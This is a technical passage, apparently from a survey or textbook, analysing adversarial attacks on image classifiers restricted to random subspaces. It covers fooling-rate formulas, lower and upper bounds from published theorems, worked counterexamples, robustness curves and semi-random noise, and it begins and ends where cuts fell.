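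The mean of a² is k/d, because the d terms have equal expected shares and the shares add up to 1. A typical alignment is therefore about √(k/d). If the 1,665 values that SimBA altered in a photograph spanned a typical random subspace, the alignment would be about 0.105, and a flat boundary would be about 9.5 times as far away as it is for an unrestricted attacker.

The dissertation *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, which uses the same distribution, gives the variance of a² as k(d − k)/(d²(d/2 + 1)). Unless k is very small, the standard deviation of the alignment a is therefore roughly √((1 − k/d)/(2d)). When k is still a small part of d, this hardly depends on k and is about 0.025 for d = 784 and 0.0018 for d = 150,528.

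### A worked example

Dohmatob and colleagues illustrate the formula with standard normal inputs, a flat boundary through the origin, k = √d and ε = √(d/k). For d = 784, this gives k = 28 and ε ≈ 5.29. If w has length 1, the score w·x is also standard normal. Half the inputs are positive, and the margin of a positive input is distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal variable.

A typical subspace has alignment √(28/784) = 0.189, so a perturbation of length 5.29 within it can reduce the margin by 5.29 × 0.189 = 1. The attacker can therefore fool every positive input with a margin of at most 1, which is about 68% of positive inputs. A typical input has length 28, so the perturbation is less than a fifth as long as the input.

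The average over subspaces is slightly lower, 67.4%, because alignment varies and a subspace below the mean alignment loses more than one equally far above it gains. The fooling rate on positive inputs is 61% for a subspace one standard deviation below the mean and 74% for one that far above it. In the larger space of colour photographs, with d = 150,528, k = 388 and ε = 19.7, these rates are 66% and 70%, and the average is 68.2%. Nearly all uniformly random subspaces of a given dimension are therefore about equally useful against a linear classifier in such a space.

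With d = 784 and the budget held at 5.29, the average runs from near the level of noise to almost 100%:

| Subspace dimension k | √(k/d) | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 12% |
| 7 | 0.094 | 37% |
| 28 | 0.189 | 67% |
| 112 | 0.378 | 95% |
| 784 | 1 | over 99.99% |

Noise of length 5.29 in a random direction fools 6%, half the value in the first row.

Dohmatob and colleagues use a general inequality instead of the Beta distribution. For any t between 0 and √(k/d), the alignment is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). This inequality is easier to extend to nonlinear classifiers, but it is loose when d is small. To cover 95% of subspaces at d = 784, t must be 0.097, which lowers the alignment in the example from 0.189 to a guaranteed 0.092 and the guaranteed fooling rate to 37%. Under the Beta distribution, 95% of subspaces have an alignment above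 0.147 and a fooling rate of at least 56%. At d = 150,528, the inequality guarantees a fooling rate of 61%. The 68% in their paper leaves out t, so it describes a typical subspace rather than a guaranteed minimum.

The distance to the boundary within V is m(x)/a(V), and one could average this distance instead of the fooling rate. For k = 1, the average distance is infinite, because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026), a paper in geometry, shows that the mean of 1/aᵖ is finite and has an explicit formula whenever p is less than the dimension of the subspace, so the mean distance exists from k = 2 onwards. The average fooling rate is finite even for k = 1, because a line that meets the boundary beyond the budget counts as one failure, however far away they meet.

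Spheres, the other shape that Guo studied, differ from flat boundaries at large budgets. Suppose the negative region is a ball of radius 28 around the origin, again with standard normal inputs and d = 784, and the attacker wants to move inputs from outside the ball to inside. A perturbation in V can cancel the part of x that lies in V, but it cannot change the part perpendicular to V. If that part alone is longer than 28, no budget is enough. With k = 28, this happens for about 47% of positive inputs, averaged over subspaces, so the average fooling rate never exceeds about 53%. With a flat boundary, the rate approaches 100% as the budget grows. Dohmatob and colleagues cite the ball as the reason one of their bounds for nonlinear classifiers has to limit the budget.

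### Uniform subspaces and pixel subspaces

The average fooling rate also depends on the distribution from which V comes. Besides uniform subspaces, Godfrey and colleagues used subspaces in which the attacker may change only k randomly chosen input values. These can be called pixel subspaces, though in a colour photograph each of a pixel's three values counts separately. They correspond more closely to an attacker who controls some of the inputs, and they take much less memory to store. Describing a uniform subspace with a tenth of the dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour photograph takes a matrix of about 2.3 billion numbers, while describing a pixel subspace takes only a list of positions.

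In a pixel subspace, the squared alignment is the sum of the squared weights of the chosen values, divided by the sum of all squared weights. Each value is in the subspace with probability k/d, so the mean of a² is k/d, the same as for uniform subspaces. But the distribution around that mean now depends on the classifier. If all weights have the same size, every pixel subspace has an alignment of exactly √(k/d). If the classifier uses a single pixel value, the alignment is 1 when V includes that value and 0 otherwise.

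One example is the one-pixel classifier f(x) = x₁ with standard normal inputs, d = 10,000, k = 100 and ε = 10. A uniform subspace has an alignment of about √0.01 = 0.1, so the attacker can fool inputs with margins up to about 1, and the average fooling rate is about 68%. A pixel subspace includes the relevant pixel with probability 1%. If it does, the attacker can fool practically every positive input, because almost none has a margin above 10. Otherwise the attacker can fool none. The average is therefore 1%, and increasing the budget cannot raise it. The two averages differ only because V is drawn differently.

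Pixel subspaces can also be the stronger choice for an attacker. If every positive input of the one-pixel classifier had a margin of 1 and the budget were 5, perturbations in a uniform subspace could change the pixel by only about 0.5 and would almost never fool the classifier, while the average fooling rate over pixel subspaces would still be 1%.

The one-pixel classifier also shows a gap in a derivation by Godfrey and colleagues. They show that the mean of a² for pixel subspaces is k/d, take the square root, and conclude that the mean alignment is √(k/d). This step is valid only if a² is constant across subspaces. For the one-pixel classifier, the mean alignment is 0.01, while √(k/d) is 0.1. They restrict the claim to subspaces drawn with "sufficient randomness", but the pixels are already drawn as randomly as possible, and whether the claim holds depends on how evenly the classifier's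 weights are spread.

This step causes no difficulty under the ℓ∞ norm. The chosen values' share of the sum of absolute weights takes the place of the alignment, and it involves no root and has a mean of exactly k/d. Godfrey and colleagues then replace the random share by its mean, which they call a "point estimate", and this can also be wrong. For the one-pixel classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the estimate predicts that the attacker reaches margins up to 0.1 and fools 8% of positive inputs, but the true average is 1%.

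Real networks use more than one pixel, but their gradients may still be spread unevenly. Godfrey and colleagues tried both kinds of subspace on MNIST, with a small convolutional network and an ℓ2 budget, and found similar results. This suggests that the network's gradients are spread over many pixels. They used only pixel subspaces on their colour photographs, so the evidence that the choice of subspace makes little difference comes from a single small network.

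### When equal averages describe different risks

An average fooling rate of 1% can mean that every subspace fools about 1% of inputs or that one subspace in a hundred fools all of them. Both cases can occur with the one-pixel classifier. With pixel subspaces and a budget of 10, a few subspaces fool every input and the rest fool none. With uniform subspaces and a budget of 0.125, the average is also 1%, but nearly every subspace fools close to 1% of inputs.

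The difference matters when an attacker can draw more than one subspace. An attacker who draws 100 pixel subspaces has a 63% chance of finding one that fools nearly every positive input. The best of 100 uniform subspaces would typically fool only about 1.2% of these inputs, because the subspaces' alignments are nearly equal. A defender who saw only the two averages would consider the two cases equally safe.

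Most uniform subspaces fool the classifier on the inputs with the smallest margins, and hardly any fool it on the rest. With pixel subspaces, practically every positive input is at equal risk, and whether the classifier is fooled depends on whether the draw includes the right pixel. Defending the most vulnerable inputs, for example by having a person check images with small margins, could therefore work in the uniform case but not in the pixel case.

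Godfrey and colleagues test each subspace on a single image, so their measurement cannot distinguish these cases. The mean of the recorded successes and failures is the average rate, but the record would look the same whether the successes came from unusual subspaces or from unusual images. Telling the cases apart requires testing many images in each subspace and reporting how FR(V; ε) varies between subspaces. Here it would be enough to add the share of subspaces that fool the classifier on more than half of the inputs, which is 1% for the pixel subspaces and practically zero for the uniform ones.

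## Lower bounds on the average for nonlinear classifiers

When the decision boundary is flat, an input's margin and the subspace's alignment with the gradient determine whether an attacker can fool the classifier. These two numbers are not enough for a neural network, because its gradient differs between inputs and changes as the attacker moves. Dohmatob and colleagues prove lower bounds on the average fooling rate that closely resemble the linear formula, under assumptions about how well the subspace aligns with the gradient, how long the gradient is and how fast it changes.

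### Viable subspaces

Write η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ for the direction of the gradient at x. The alignment of V at x is then ‖Π_V η(x)‖, which can vary between inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace V, fixed or random, adversarially (α, δ)-viable if

P(‖Π_V η(X)‖ ≥ α, given f(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the choice of input and, if V is random, the choice of V. For example, in a (0.1, 0.05)-viable subspace, the alignment reaches 0.1 in at least 95% of cases.

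Uniformly random subspaces satisfy this for every classifier. Since V is drawn uniformly and independently of the input, its alignment with η(x) has the same Beta distribution at every x, even if the gradient's direction changes between inputs. The inequality from the linear case therefore still holds, with α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2exp(−t²d/2) for any t between 0 and √(k/d).

For other subspaces, viability is a real restriction. With the one-pixel classifier and pixel subspaces of 100 values out of 10,000, for example, δ is at least 0.99 for every α. (Subspaces built from a network's own gradients can also be viable, as a later section explains.)

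### What the gradient must do

A well-aligned subspace is of little use if the gradient is close to zero or turns away before the attacker arrives. Both bounds therefore assume that the gradient has length at least β at a share 1 − γ or more of the positive inputs. Each then limits how fast the gradient may change:

- Lipschitz gradients: between any two points, the gradient changes by at most L times their distance.
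- Nearly constant gradients: within a distance R of any input, the gradient changes by at most θ.

Networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid can satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, t), generally cannot, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The second condition allows small jumps.

Multiplying the score by ten multiplies β, L and θ by ten, so only their ratios can matter. The ratio β/L is the distance over which the gradient could change by as much as β, and θ/β is the largest change in the gradient as a fraction of its minimum length.

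With Lipschitz gradients and a budget ε ≤ αβ/L, Theorem 3 of the paper gives

E_V[FR(V; ε)] ≥ P(m(X) ≤ αε/2, given f(X) > 0) − δ − γ.

With nearly constant gradients, α > θ/β and ε ≤ R, Theorem 5 gives

E_V[FR(V; ε)] ≥ P(m(X) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε, given f(X) > 0) − δ − γ.

The condition α > θ/β is hard to meet for small subspaces. With k = 28 and d = 784, a typical alignment is 0.189, so the condition allows the gradient to change by at most 19% of its length within the budget. With k = 1 and d = 150,528, it allows a change of only about 0.26%.

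### How the proof works

Take a positive input x, let g be the length of its gradient and let a be the alignment of V at x. The attacker walks a distance s within V, straight down the projected gradient. The score starts to fall at a rate of ag, and under the Lipschitz condition curvature can add back at most Ls²/2. The score after s steps of unit length is therefore at most

f(x) − ags + Ls²/2.

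This parabola reaches zero only if f(x) ≤ a²g²/(2L). If it does, the first crossing is at

s = 2f(x) / (ag + √(a²g² − 2Lf(x))) ≤ 2f(x)/(ag) = 2m(x)/a.

So the boundary within V is at most 2m(x)/a away, twice the distance for a flat boundary. The factor of two comes from the worst case, where the parabola just touches zero and the square root vanishes. When curvature is negligible, the square root is close to ag and the crossing is about m(x)/a away.

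An attacker with budget ε can therefore fool x if m(x) ≤ aε/2 and the parabola reaches zero. Both conditions hold if a ≥ α, g ≥ β, ε ≤ αβ/L and m(x) ≤ αε/2.

The last step is to average over V, and so over random pairs of a positive input and a subspace. The alignment is below α in at most a fraction δ of these pairs, and the gradient is shorter than β in at most a fraction γ. The proof counts every pair with either problem as a failure, so the bound subtracts δ + γ.

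When the gradient is nearly constant, the curvature term is θs instead of Ls²/2. The score then stays below the line f(x) − (ag − θ)s, which reaches zero at s = m(x)/(a − θ/g). Because this bound is linear rather than quadratic, the factor of two does not appear, but the bound holds only up to distance R.

The Lipschitz bound does not need the full factor of two either. If the attacker simply takes a step of length ε, the parabola shows that the label flips when m(x) ≤ aε − Lε²/(2g). One can therefore replace αε/2 in the bound by

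αε(1 − Lε/(2αβ)).

The bracket falls from 1 for very small budgets to 1/2 at the largest permitted budget. Dohmatob and colleagues present the linear result as the special case L = 0 of their Lipschitz bound, but the bound as printed recovers only half the effective alignment. The sharper version and Theorem 5 with θ = 0 both recover all of it.

### An upper bound, and a disc the attacker cannot reach

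For convex scores, Dohmatob and colleagues also prove an upper bound (Theorem 4). If the alignment of V is at most α̃ at every positive input, then

FR(V; ε) ≤ P(m(X) ≤ α̃ε, given f(X) > 0).

A convex function never lies below its tangent, so a displacement v in V leaves the score at f(x) − ag‖v‖ or higher. Reaching zero therefore takes a displacement of length at least m(x)/a. (The published proof assumes that the shortest route within V follows the projected gradient. This is true for balls but not for every ellipsoid, and the tangent argument does not need it.)

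For a convex score with Lipschitz gradients, the distance to the boundary within V thus lies between m(x)/a and 2m(x)/a, provided the parabola reaches zero. The paper calls the upper bound "matching", but a factor of two in distance can change the fooling rate substantially. In the linear example with standard normal inputs, halving the reachable margin from 1 to 0.5 lowers the fooling rate from 68% to 38%.

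A disc in the plane shows the gap and the need for a limit on ε. Let the negative region be the disc of radius 1 around the origin, with score (‖x‖² − 1)/2, and let the attacker move only horizontally. At the point (3, 0.8), the score is 4.32 and the projected gradient has length 3, so the boundary should be between 1.44 and 2.88 away. The true distance is 2.4, since the attacker enters the disc at (0.6, 0.8).

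At the starting point (3, 1.2), the score is 4.72 and 2m(x)/a is 3.15, not much more than before. But a horizontal step keeps the point at height 1.2, above the top of the disc at height 1. The score after a step of length s towards the disc's centre line is 4.72 − 3s + s²/2, which has a minimum of 0.22 and so never reaches zero. A bound without the limit would count this point as fooled at a budget of 3.15, although no budget is enough.

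The same thing happens in the 784-dimensional example with a ball of radius 28, where at most 53% of positive inputs can enter the ball by moving within a random 28-dimensional subspace, however large the budget. Here L = 1 and β = 28. With t = 0.1, the largest permitted budget is about 2.5, and the bound guarantees a fooling rate of about 9%. Using a budget of 28 despite the limit would give a rate of nearly 90%, which is impossible.

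### How much the bound gives away

The linear classifier is a good test because its exact average is known. With d = 784, k = 28, standard normal inputs and ε = 5.29, as before, and t = 0.1, we get α = 0.189 − 0.1 = 0.089 and δ = 2exp(−3.92) ≈ 0.04. Theorem 5 with θ = γ = 0 then guarantees that the attacker can fool inputs with margins up to 0.089 × 5.29 = 0.47. These are 36% of positive inputs, and subtracting δ gives a lower bound of 32% on the average. The exact average is 67%, or 68% for a subspace of typical alignment. The Lipschitz bound as printed guarantees only 15%.

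Most of the loss comes from t, which cuts the alignment by more than half. A smaller t raises α but also raises δ, and no choice of t gives a guarantee of more than about 32%. Under the Beta distribution, 95% of subspaces have a fooling rate of at least 56%, so using it instead of the inequality raises the guarantee to 56 − 5 = 51%.

The remaining 16 points arise because the argument treats every subspace above the threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold, and every subspace below it as contributing nothing. Both simplifications weaken the bound less in higher dimensions, where alignments vary less.

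The 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues has the constant 1 − θ/(αβ) where the published theorem has α − θ/β, and the proof supports the published constant. For a flat boundary, the preprint's constant equals 1 for every viable subspace, as if confining the attacker to V were no disadvantage. In the example with d = 784, the preprint's version would give a lower bound of 96%, which is above the true average of 67%.

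### The plug-in estimate

One can avoid choosing a threshold by using the whole distribution of alignments. Take n positive inputs that played no part in training and compute the margin mᵢ of each. If the boundary near the i-th input is flat, a random subspace fools it exactly when the alignment is at least mᵢ/ε. Averaging the probability of this over the inputs gives the plug-in estimate

(1/n) Σᵢ P(a ≥ mᵢ/ε), where a² has a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2.

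Suppose d = 784, k = 28, ε = 5.29 and there are two inputs, with margins 0.8 and 1.2. They require alignments of at least 0.151 and 0.227, which a random subspace has with probabilities of about 93% and 6%. The estimate is the average of these probabilities, about 50%. Computing it requires one gradient per input and no attack.

Whether the estimate is a bound depends on the shape of the score. Apart from sampling error:

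- for a linear score, it equals the average fooling rate;
- for a convex score, it is an upper bound, by the tangent argument;
- for a concave score, it is a lower bound, because the score falls at least as fast as its tangent predicts.

A network's score is generally none of these, so the estimate is only an approximation. If we know θ or L, we can make it a lower bound again by requiring more alignment. With nearly constant gradients, the threshold rises from mᵢ/ε to mᵢ/ε + θ/gᵢ for budgets up to R, where gᵢ is the length of the gradient at the i-th input. With Lipschitz gradients, it rises to mᵢ/ε + Lε/(2gᵢ). These versions don't require α or δ, and they use each input's gradient length instead of a common minimum.

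Finding L or θ for a real network is difficult. Both are worst cases over all directions, while the proof uses only the curvature along the attacker's path. In a small random subspace, most of that path is perpendicular to the gradient. Paiton and colleagues found less curvature in random directions than in those where the boundary is closest, so the plain estimate may well be better than a worst-case L suggests and is worth trying, though it is still not guaranteed.

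The Beta probabilities also require uniformly random subspaces. For pixel subspaces, one would have to compute the alignment of each drawn subspace with each gradient.

### The experiments

Dohmatob and colleagues compared their formula with projected gradient descent attacks inside random subspaces of various dimensions. On simulated data, they used two-layer ReLU networks with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units. The inputs were standard normal, and the true label depended on a single coordinate. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained only the output layer of others. They repeated each measurement in five independent runs.

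The experiments on real data used LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained with and without adversarial training to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 8 apart. A harder test used a ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. In every case, the measured fooling rate was above the theoretical curve. Adversarial training lowered the rate only slightly.

An attack can miss perturbations that fool the classifier, but every one it finds is real, so if the measured rate is above the curve, the true rate on those images is too. But the curves are not proven bounds for these networks. The experiments used Theorem 5 with θ = 0 and R = ∞, which assumes that the gradient never changes. Dohmatob and colleagues say only that these values "work for our experiments". The results therefore show that a linear formula stayed below the measured rate for a handful of networks. They don't show that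 the networks satisfied the theorem's premises, and a curve that is much too low would pass the same test.

The curves often differed visibly from the measurements, which Dohmatob and colleagues attribute to using only first-order information. That can't be the whole explanation if the curves use the α and δ of the general inequality, because the formula gives 32% instead of 67% even in the linear example above, where first-order information is perfect. They also state that the gap disappears when the target region is a half-space or an ellipsoid. This is true for half-spaces, but the disc example shows that it fails for ellipsoids.

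These measurements date from 2022 and 2023 and used networks that were small even then. The closest recent evidence is a 2026 curvature study by Paiton and colleagues, which found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. A first-order estimate should therefore be more accurate for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

### Which networks the theorems cover

Applying Theorem 5 to a network requires a proof that its gradients are long and nearly constant. Dohmatob and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks of fixed depth whose hidden layers keep their random initial weights. The output layer may be random or trained; the trained case is called the random features regime. For inputs of length √d, they find that a subspace with constant alignment contains perturbations of constant length that fool the network on most inputs. These perturbations are about √d times shorter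 than the inputs.

Constant alignment excludes the small random subspaces that motivated the work. In the lemma, the gradient may change by a fraction 1/(log D)^M of its length, where M is the number of layers and D is the largest width. The lemma also requires every layer, including the input, to have at least about (log D)^(40M) units. The permitted change is therefore at least about d^(−1/40), and a random subspace has a larger alignment than this only if k is above roughly d^0.95. If the hidden constants are 1, this threshold is about 83,000 of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph, whereas SimBA needed 1,665. The required widths are also far larger than those of any network in use, and the experiments used only 100 hidden units. The result is asymptotic and does not explain why SimBA succeeds.

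The other case is the lazy regime, in which training leaves the weights very close to their random initial values. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that for two-layer ReLU networks in this regime, a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the label. Their proof shows that the score is bounded and that the gradient is long and hardly changes nearby, as Theorem 5 requires. They did not consider subspaces.

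From this, Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that a viable subspace fools a lazy network at a rate of at least 1 − δ once the budget reaches the largest possible margin, c. But their theorem requires a larger budget, c/(α − θ/β), which is 10c if the gradient is constant and the alignment is 0.1. This budget must also stay below R, and the corollary does not ensure this for small subspaces.

The lazy regime is a real restriction, not just a convenience of the proof. Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, scaled every image to length 1, and limited how far the weights could move. With d = 784, 1,000 hidden units and weights kept close to their starting values, robust accuracy collapsed once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d, or 0.18. When they let the weights move slightly further than 25/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, training produced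 networks that completely resisted projected gradient descent at a perturbation size of 0.2. A theorem covering all trained networks at that perturbation size would have to account for these networks.

### Fully trained networks and more than two labels

Dohmatob and colleagues say that they cannot extend their theory to fully trained networks. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) does cover networks far from their initial weights, for data that fall into q well-separated clusters. The networks are two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. If both labels have a sizeable share of the clusters, a single vector changes the predicted label of nearly every input when the attacker adds it to one class and subtracts it from the other. Its length is of order √(d/q), and the same vector works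 for every network that such training can produce. A network that withstands perturbations of length √d/8 also exists for the same data, but this training does not produce it.

The line through that vector therefore has a fooling rate close to 1. But a random subspace almost never contains this line, and the theorem does not cover attacks that can use only the line's projection onto the subspace. Frei and colleagues explain the weakness by showing that the network responds to all the cluster directions at once, much as a linear classifier would. A subspace version similar to Theorem 5 is therefore plausible, but it needs its own proof.

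Such a theorem would also have to depend on the architecture, because good accuracy and gradient training do not by themselves imply a high fooling rate. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, show that on clustered data of this kind, a shallow network with a polynomial version of the ReLU activation becomes robust under the same type of training.

More recent proofs cover convolutional networks, though still with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width. Its proof uses the geometry of rotations instead of following a gradient, so it does not directly extend to attacks confined to a subspace.

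The 2026 theorem of Daniely and Mehalel is easier to adapt because it makes the same kind of assumptions as Theorem 5. It limits the gradient change to at most a third within twice the largest likely margin. With these limits, the condition in Theorem 5 becomes (α − 1/3) × 2 ≥ 1, so the attacker succeeds on most inputs if the alignment α is at least 5/6. A random subspace has that alignment when k is about 70% of d or more. The gradient varies less as the network grows, so the attack should work with smaller subspaces on larger networks.

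None of these papers covers random subspaces in fully trained networks, and that case still seems open. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024), which studies patterns that mislead object detectors, cites the bounds only as background.

All the bounds also assume two labels, and Dohmatob and colleagues describe extending them to more labels as non-trivial. A partial extension follows from their proof. For each input, pick one rival label and let f be the predicted label's lead over that rival. If an attacker brings this lead below zero, the predicted label no longer wins, whichever label replaces it. The two-label bound for f is therefore also a lower bound on the label-change rate. It counts only the cases where the chosen rival overtakes the predicted label, so it will be too low when several rivals are close.

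### Bounded regions and uniform data

The 2022 preprint contains another lower bound, which doesn't use gradients. Suppose the positive region is closed and bounded, and positive inputs are spread uniformly over it. Dohmatob and colleagues show that adding one fixed vector can then move nearly all of them out of the region, even if the vector is very short compared with a typical input.

The simplest case is a ball of radius 1. If every point shifts by the same vector of length ε, the points that remain inside form the overlap of two balls. This overlap fits into a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so it takes up at most (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) of the original ball's volume, which is less than exp(−ε²d/8). For d = 784 and ε = 0.2, at least 98% of the points leave the ball for any shift direction. This happens because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface in high dimensions, and a shift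 in almost any direction moves most points slightly outward.

For other shapes, the proof uses a rearrangement inequality. Among all regions of a given volume, a ball keeps the largest share of its points inside under a random shift, so it is the hardest case for the attacker.

This bound is much stronger than the ones above, since it implies that random noise would work as well as an attack. It is this strong because it assumes uniformly distributed data. Nearly every point in a large region of pixel space looks like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of that region. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that real image classes are so strongly localised that they violate the assumptions of related theorems.

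Dohmatob and colleagues conjectured that a weaker condition would probably suffice: the density of positive inputs stays above some positive minimum throughout the region. This condition does not guarantee a fooling rate near 100%. If 10% of the inputs are spread uniformly over the unit ball and the other 90% lie within 0.5 of its centre, the density is at least a tenth of the uniform density everywhere in the ball. But a shift of 0.2 leaves that 90% inside the ball, so the fooling rate is at most 10%. The published version omits both the theorem and the conjecture, although its closing remarks still mention the result.

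## How the rate depends on perturbation size and dimension

Plotting the fooling rate against every possible budget gives the fooling curve. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, measured in the attacker's norm and within whatever subspace the attacker may use. For an attacker who always finds the best perturbation for each input, the curve is

F(ε) = P(D(X) ≤ ε).

As a function of ε, the fooling rate is the cumulative distribution function of the distances, the share of inputs whose distance is ε or less. It never falls as ε grows, because a larger ε still allows every smaller perturbation. It can level off below 100%, as in the earlier ball example, where no perturbation in V moves some of the inputs into the other region.

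*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε in this way. *Adversarial Frontiers* plots robust accuracy against ε instead, so its curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows.

Other summaries of robustness follow from the curve. The median distance is the budget at which F reaches 50%, and the mean distance is the area between the curve and the 100% line. Where the curve is steep, many inputs lie at about that distance.

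This guarantee does not hold for a single fixed direction if the step must have length exactly ε. In the earlier number line example, the negative region lies between 0 and 1. Moving the positive input at 1.2 left by 0.5 makes it negative, but moving it left by 2 takes it past the negative region to −0.8, where it is positive again.

### Curves that cross

Suppose every input of classifier A lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary, while half the inputs of classifier B lie at distance 0.2 and half at distance 3. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, an attacker fools A on no inputs and B on half of them. With a budget of 1.5, the attacker fools A on every input and B still on only half. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on the budget. In general, the ranking is clear only if one classifier's fooling rate stays below the other's at every budget.

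The curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. Both classifiers in the proof are perfectly accurate and take one-dimensional inputs.

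The same paper gives two linear classifiers whose curves cross under the ℓ2 norm but not under ℓ∞. This can happen because switching norms rescales each classifier's curve by a different factor. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary are equal for a linear classifier that uses one pixel, while the ℓ∞ distances are 28 times smaller for one that weights 784 pixels equally.

Crossings are common among real defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* compared 20 published CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, nearly all trained to resist attacks. Moving away from the standard benchmark budget shifted 17 of the CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places under ℓ∞. Only one ℓ∞ pair crossed above the benchmark budget, so most of the ℓ∞ reordering probably happens below it. Differences in ordinary accuracy matter more at smaller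 budgets, since robust accuracy at zero budget equals ordinary accuracy.

*Adversarial Frontiers* proposes ranking models by the area under their robustness curves, to avoid choosing a budget. Its index is this area divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real model on each input. The area equals the mean distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, so the index ranks models by mean distance. In the example above, the mean is 1.6 for B and 1 for A, and the index would be 0.8 for B and 0.5 for A. B therefore ranks higher, although an attacker limited to 0.5 can fool it on half its inputs and cannot fool A on any. The index still depends on a judgement about budgets, because it weights all budgets equally, including those too large to matter in practice.

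### Semi-random noise

An attacker confined to a subspace needs larger perturbations to reach the same fooling rate. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how much the distance from an image to the boundary increases from its original value r when perturbations must lie in a uniformly random subspace of dimension k. They called such perturbations semi-random noise because the subspace is random but the attacker picks the best perturbation inside it.

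Since a typical alignment is √(k/d), the distance to a flat boundary grows from r to about r√(d/k). When k is 1% of d, this is 10r. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a perturbation ten times the minimum may still be invisible in a photograph. They built a subspace from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/k = 228. Adding a faint pattern of these words made a network label a potted flower as a pineapple, though the photograph looked unchanged.

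The paper's first theorem covers flat boundaries with any number of labels. It bounds the ratio of the two distances between √ζ₁·√(d/k) and √ζ₂·√(d/k), where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on k and a chosen error level δ, but not on d. The theorem guarantees these bounds with probability 1 − 2(L + 1)δ for L labels. The paper illustrates the constants at δ = 0.05, where this probability is 70% for two labels and below zero for ten. A smaller δ still gives useful bounds when k is large. For example, for a photograph classifier with 1,000 labels and a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the ratio is between 9.2 and 11.0 with probability 95%.

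The rule can fail when the boundary is curved. In a small subspace, the attacker moves a distance of about r√(d/k), mostly parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). With s ≈ r√(d/k), the bend is about r²d/(2kR), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than r·d/k.

The theorem for curved boundaries requires R, the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side at the worst point, to be at least 5ζ₂·r·d/k. The boundary then bends by at most about r/10, and the limits on the distance to it within the subspace widen to 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times r√(d/k). If k is 1% of d, R must be more than 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary, and smaller subspaces require even flatter boundaries. The condition applies to each pair of labels separately,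 so sharp corners where three regions meet don't violate it.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks from 2016 or earlier, using 1,000 images for each. Two were versions of LeNet, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two were larger networks for ImageNet. With a quarter of the dimensions, the distance doubled on average, as predicted. With 1% of them, it grew by a factor of 10.4 to 11.

At 1% of the full dimension, the standard deviation of the ratio was 34% of the predicted value on MNIST, and 6% and 8% for the two ImageNet ratios. Chance differences in alignment would produce about 33% on MNIST, where the subspace has only eight dimensions, but only about 2% on ImageNet. The rest must come from curvature, competition between labels or imprecise searches. Both distances came from a search that can miss the shortest perturbation, so the average ratio could be slightly wrong in either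 direction.

Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except at corners. They did not measure R in the test, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Paiton and colleagues measured lower curvature in random subspaces, which supports the rule. They also found that in ordinarily trained networks, boundaries near images tend to curve away from the image. This would make the distance grow slightly faster than √(d/k), as it did in 2016.

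The rule does not necessarily work better for adversarially trained networks, even though their boundaries are flatter. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) reports significantly higher curvature in standard classifiers than in robust ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the theorem limits the product of curvature and distance, and adversarial training lowers the curvature while raising the distance. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training changed curvature less in random subspaces than in subspaces an attacker would choose.

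If every input's distance to the decision boundary grows by a factor of √(d/k), the fooling curve stretches horizontally by that factor. The fooling rate in a random subspace with budget ε then equals the rate of an unrestricted attacker with budget ε√(k/d).

### The same law for other norms

Godfrey and colleagues derived a version of this law for all ℓp norms and tested it on fooling curves. The ℓp norm of a perturbation r is (Σ|rᵢ|^p)^(1/p). It is the sum of absolute changes when p = 1 and approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows.

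Each p has a partner q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a linear score, a perturbation of ℓp norm ε can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖_q (this is Hölder's inequality), and some perturbation achieves this. If the attacker may change only the values in a set I, only the weights in I count. The attacker can therefore fool x exactly when

|f(x)| ≤ ε‖w_I‖_q,

where w_I keeps the weights in I and sets the others to zero.

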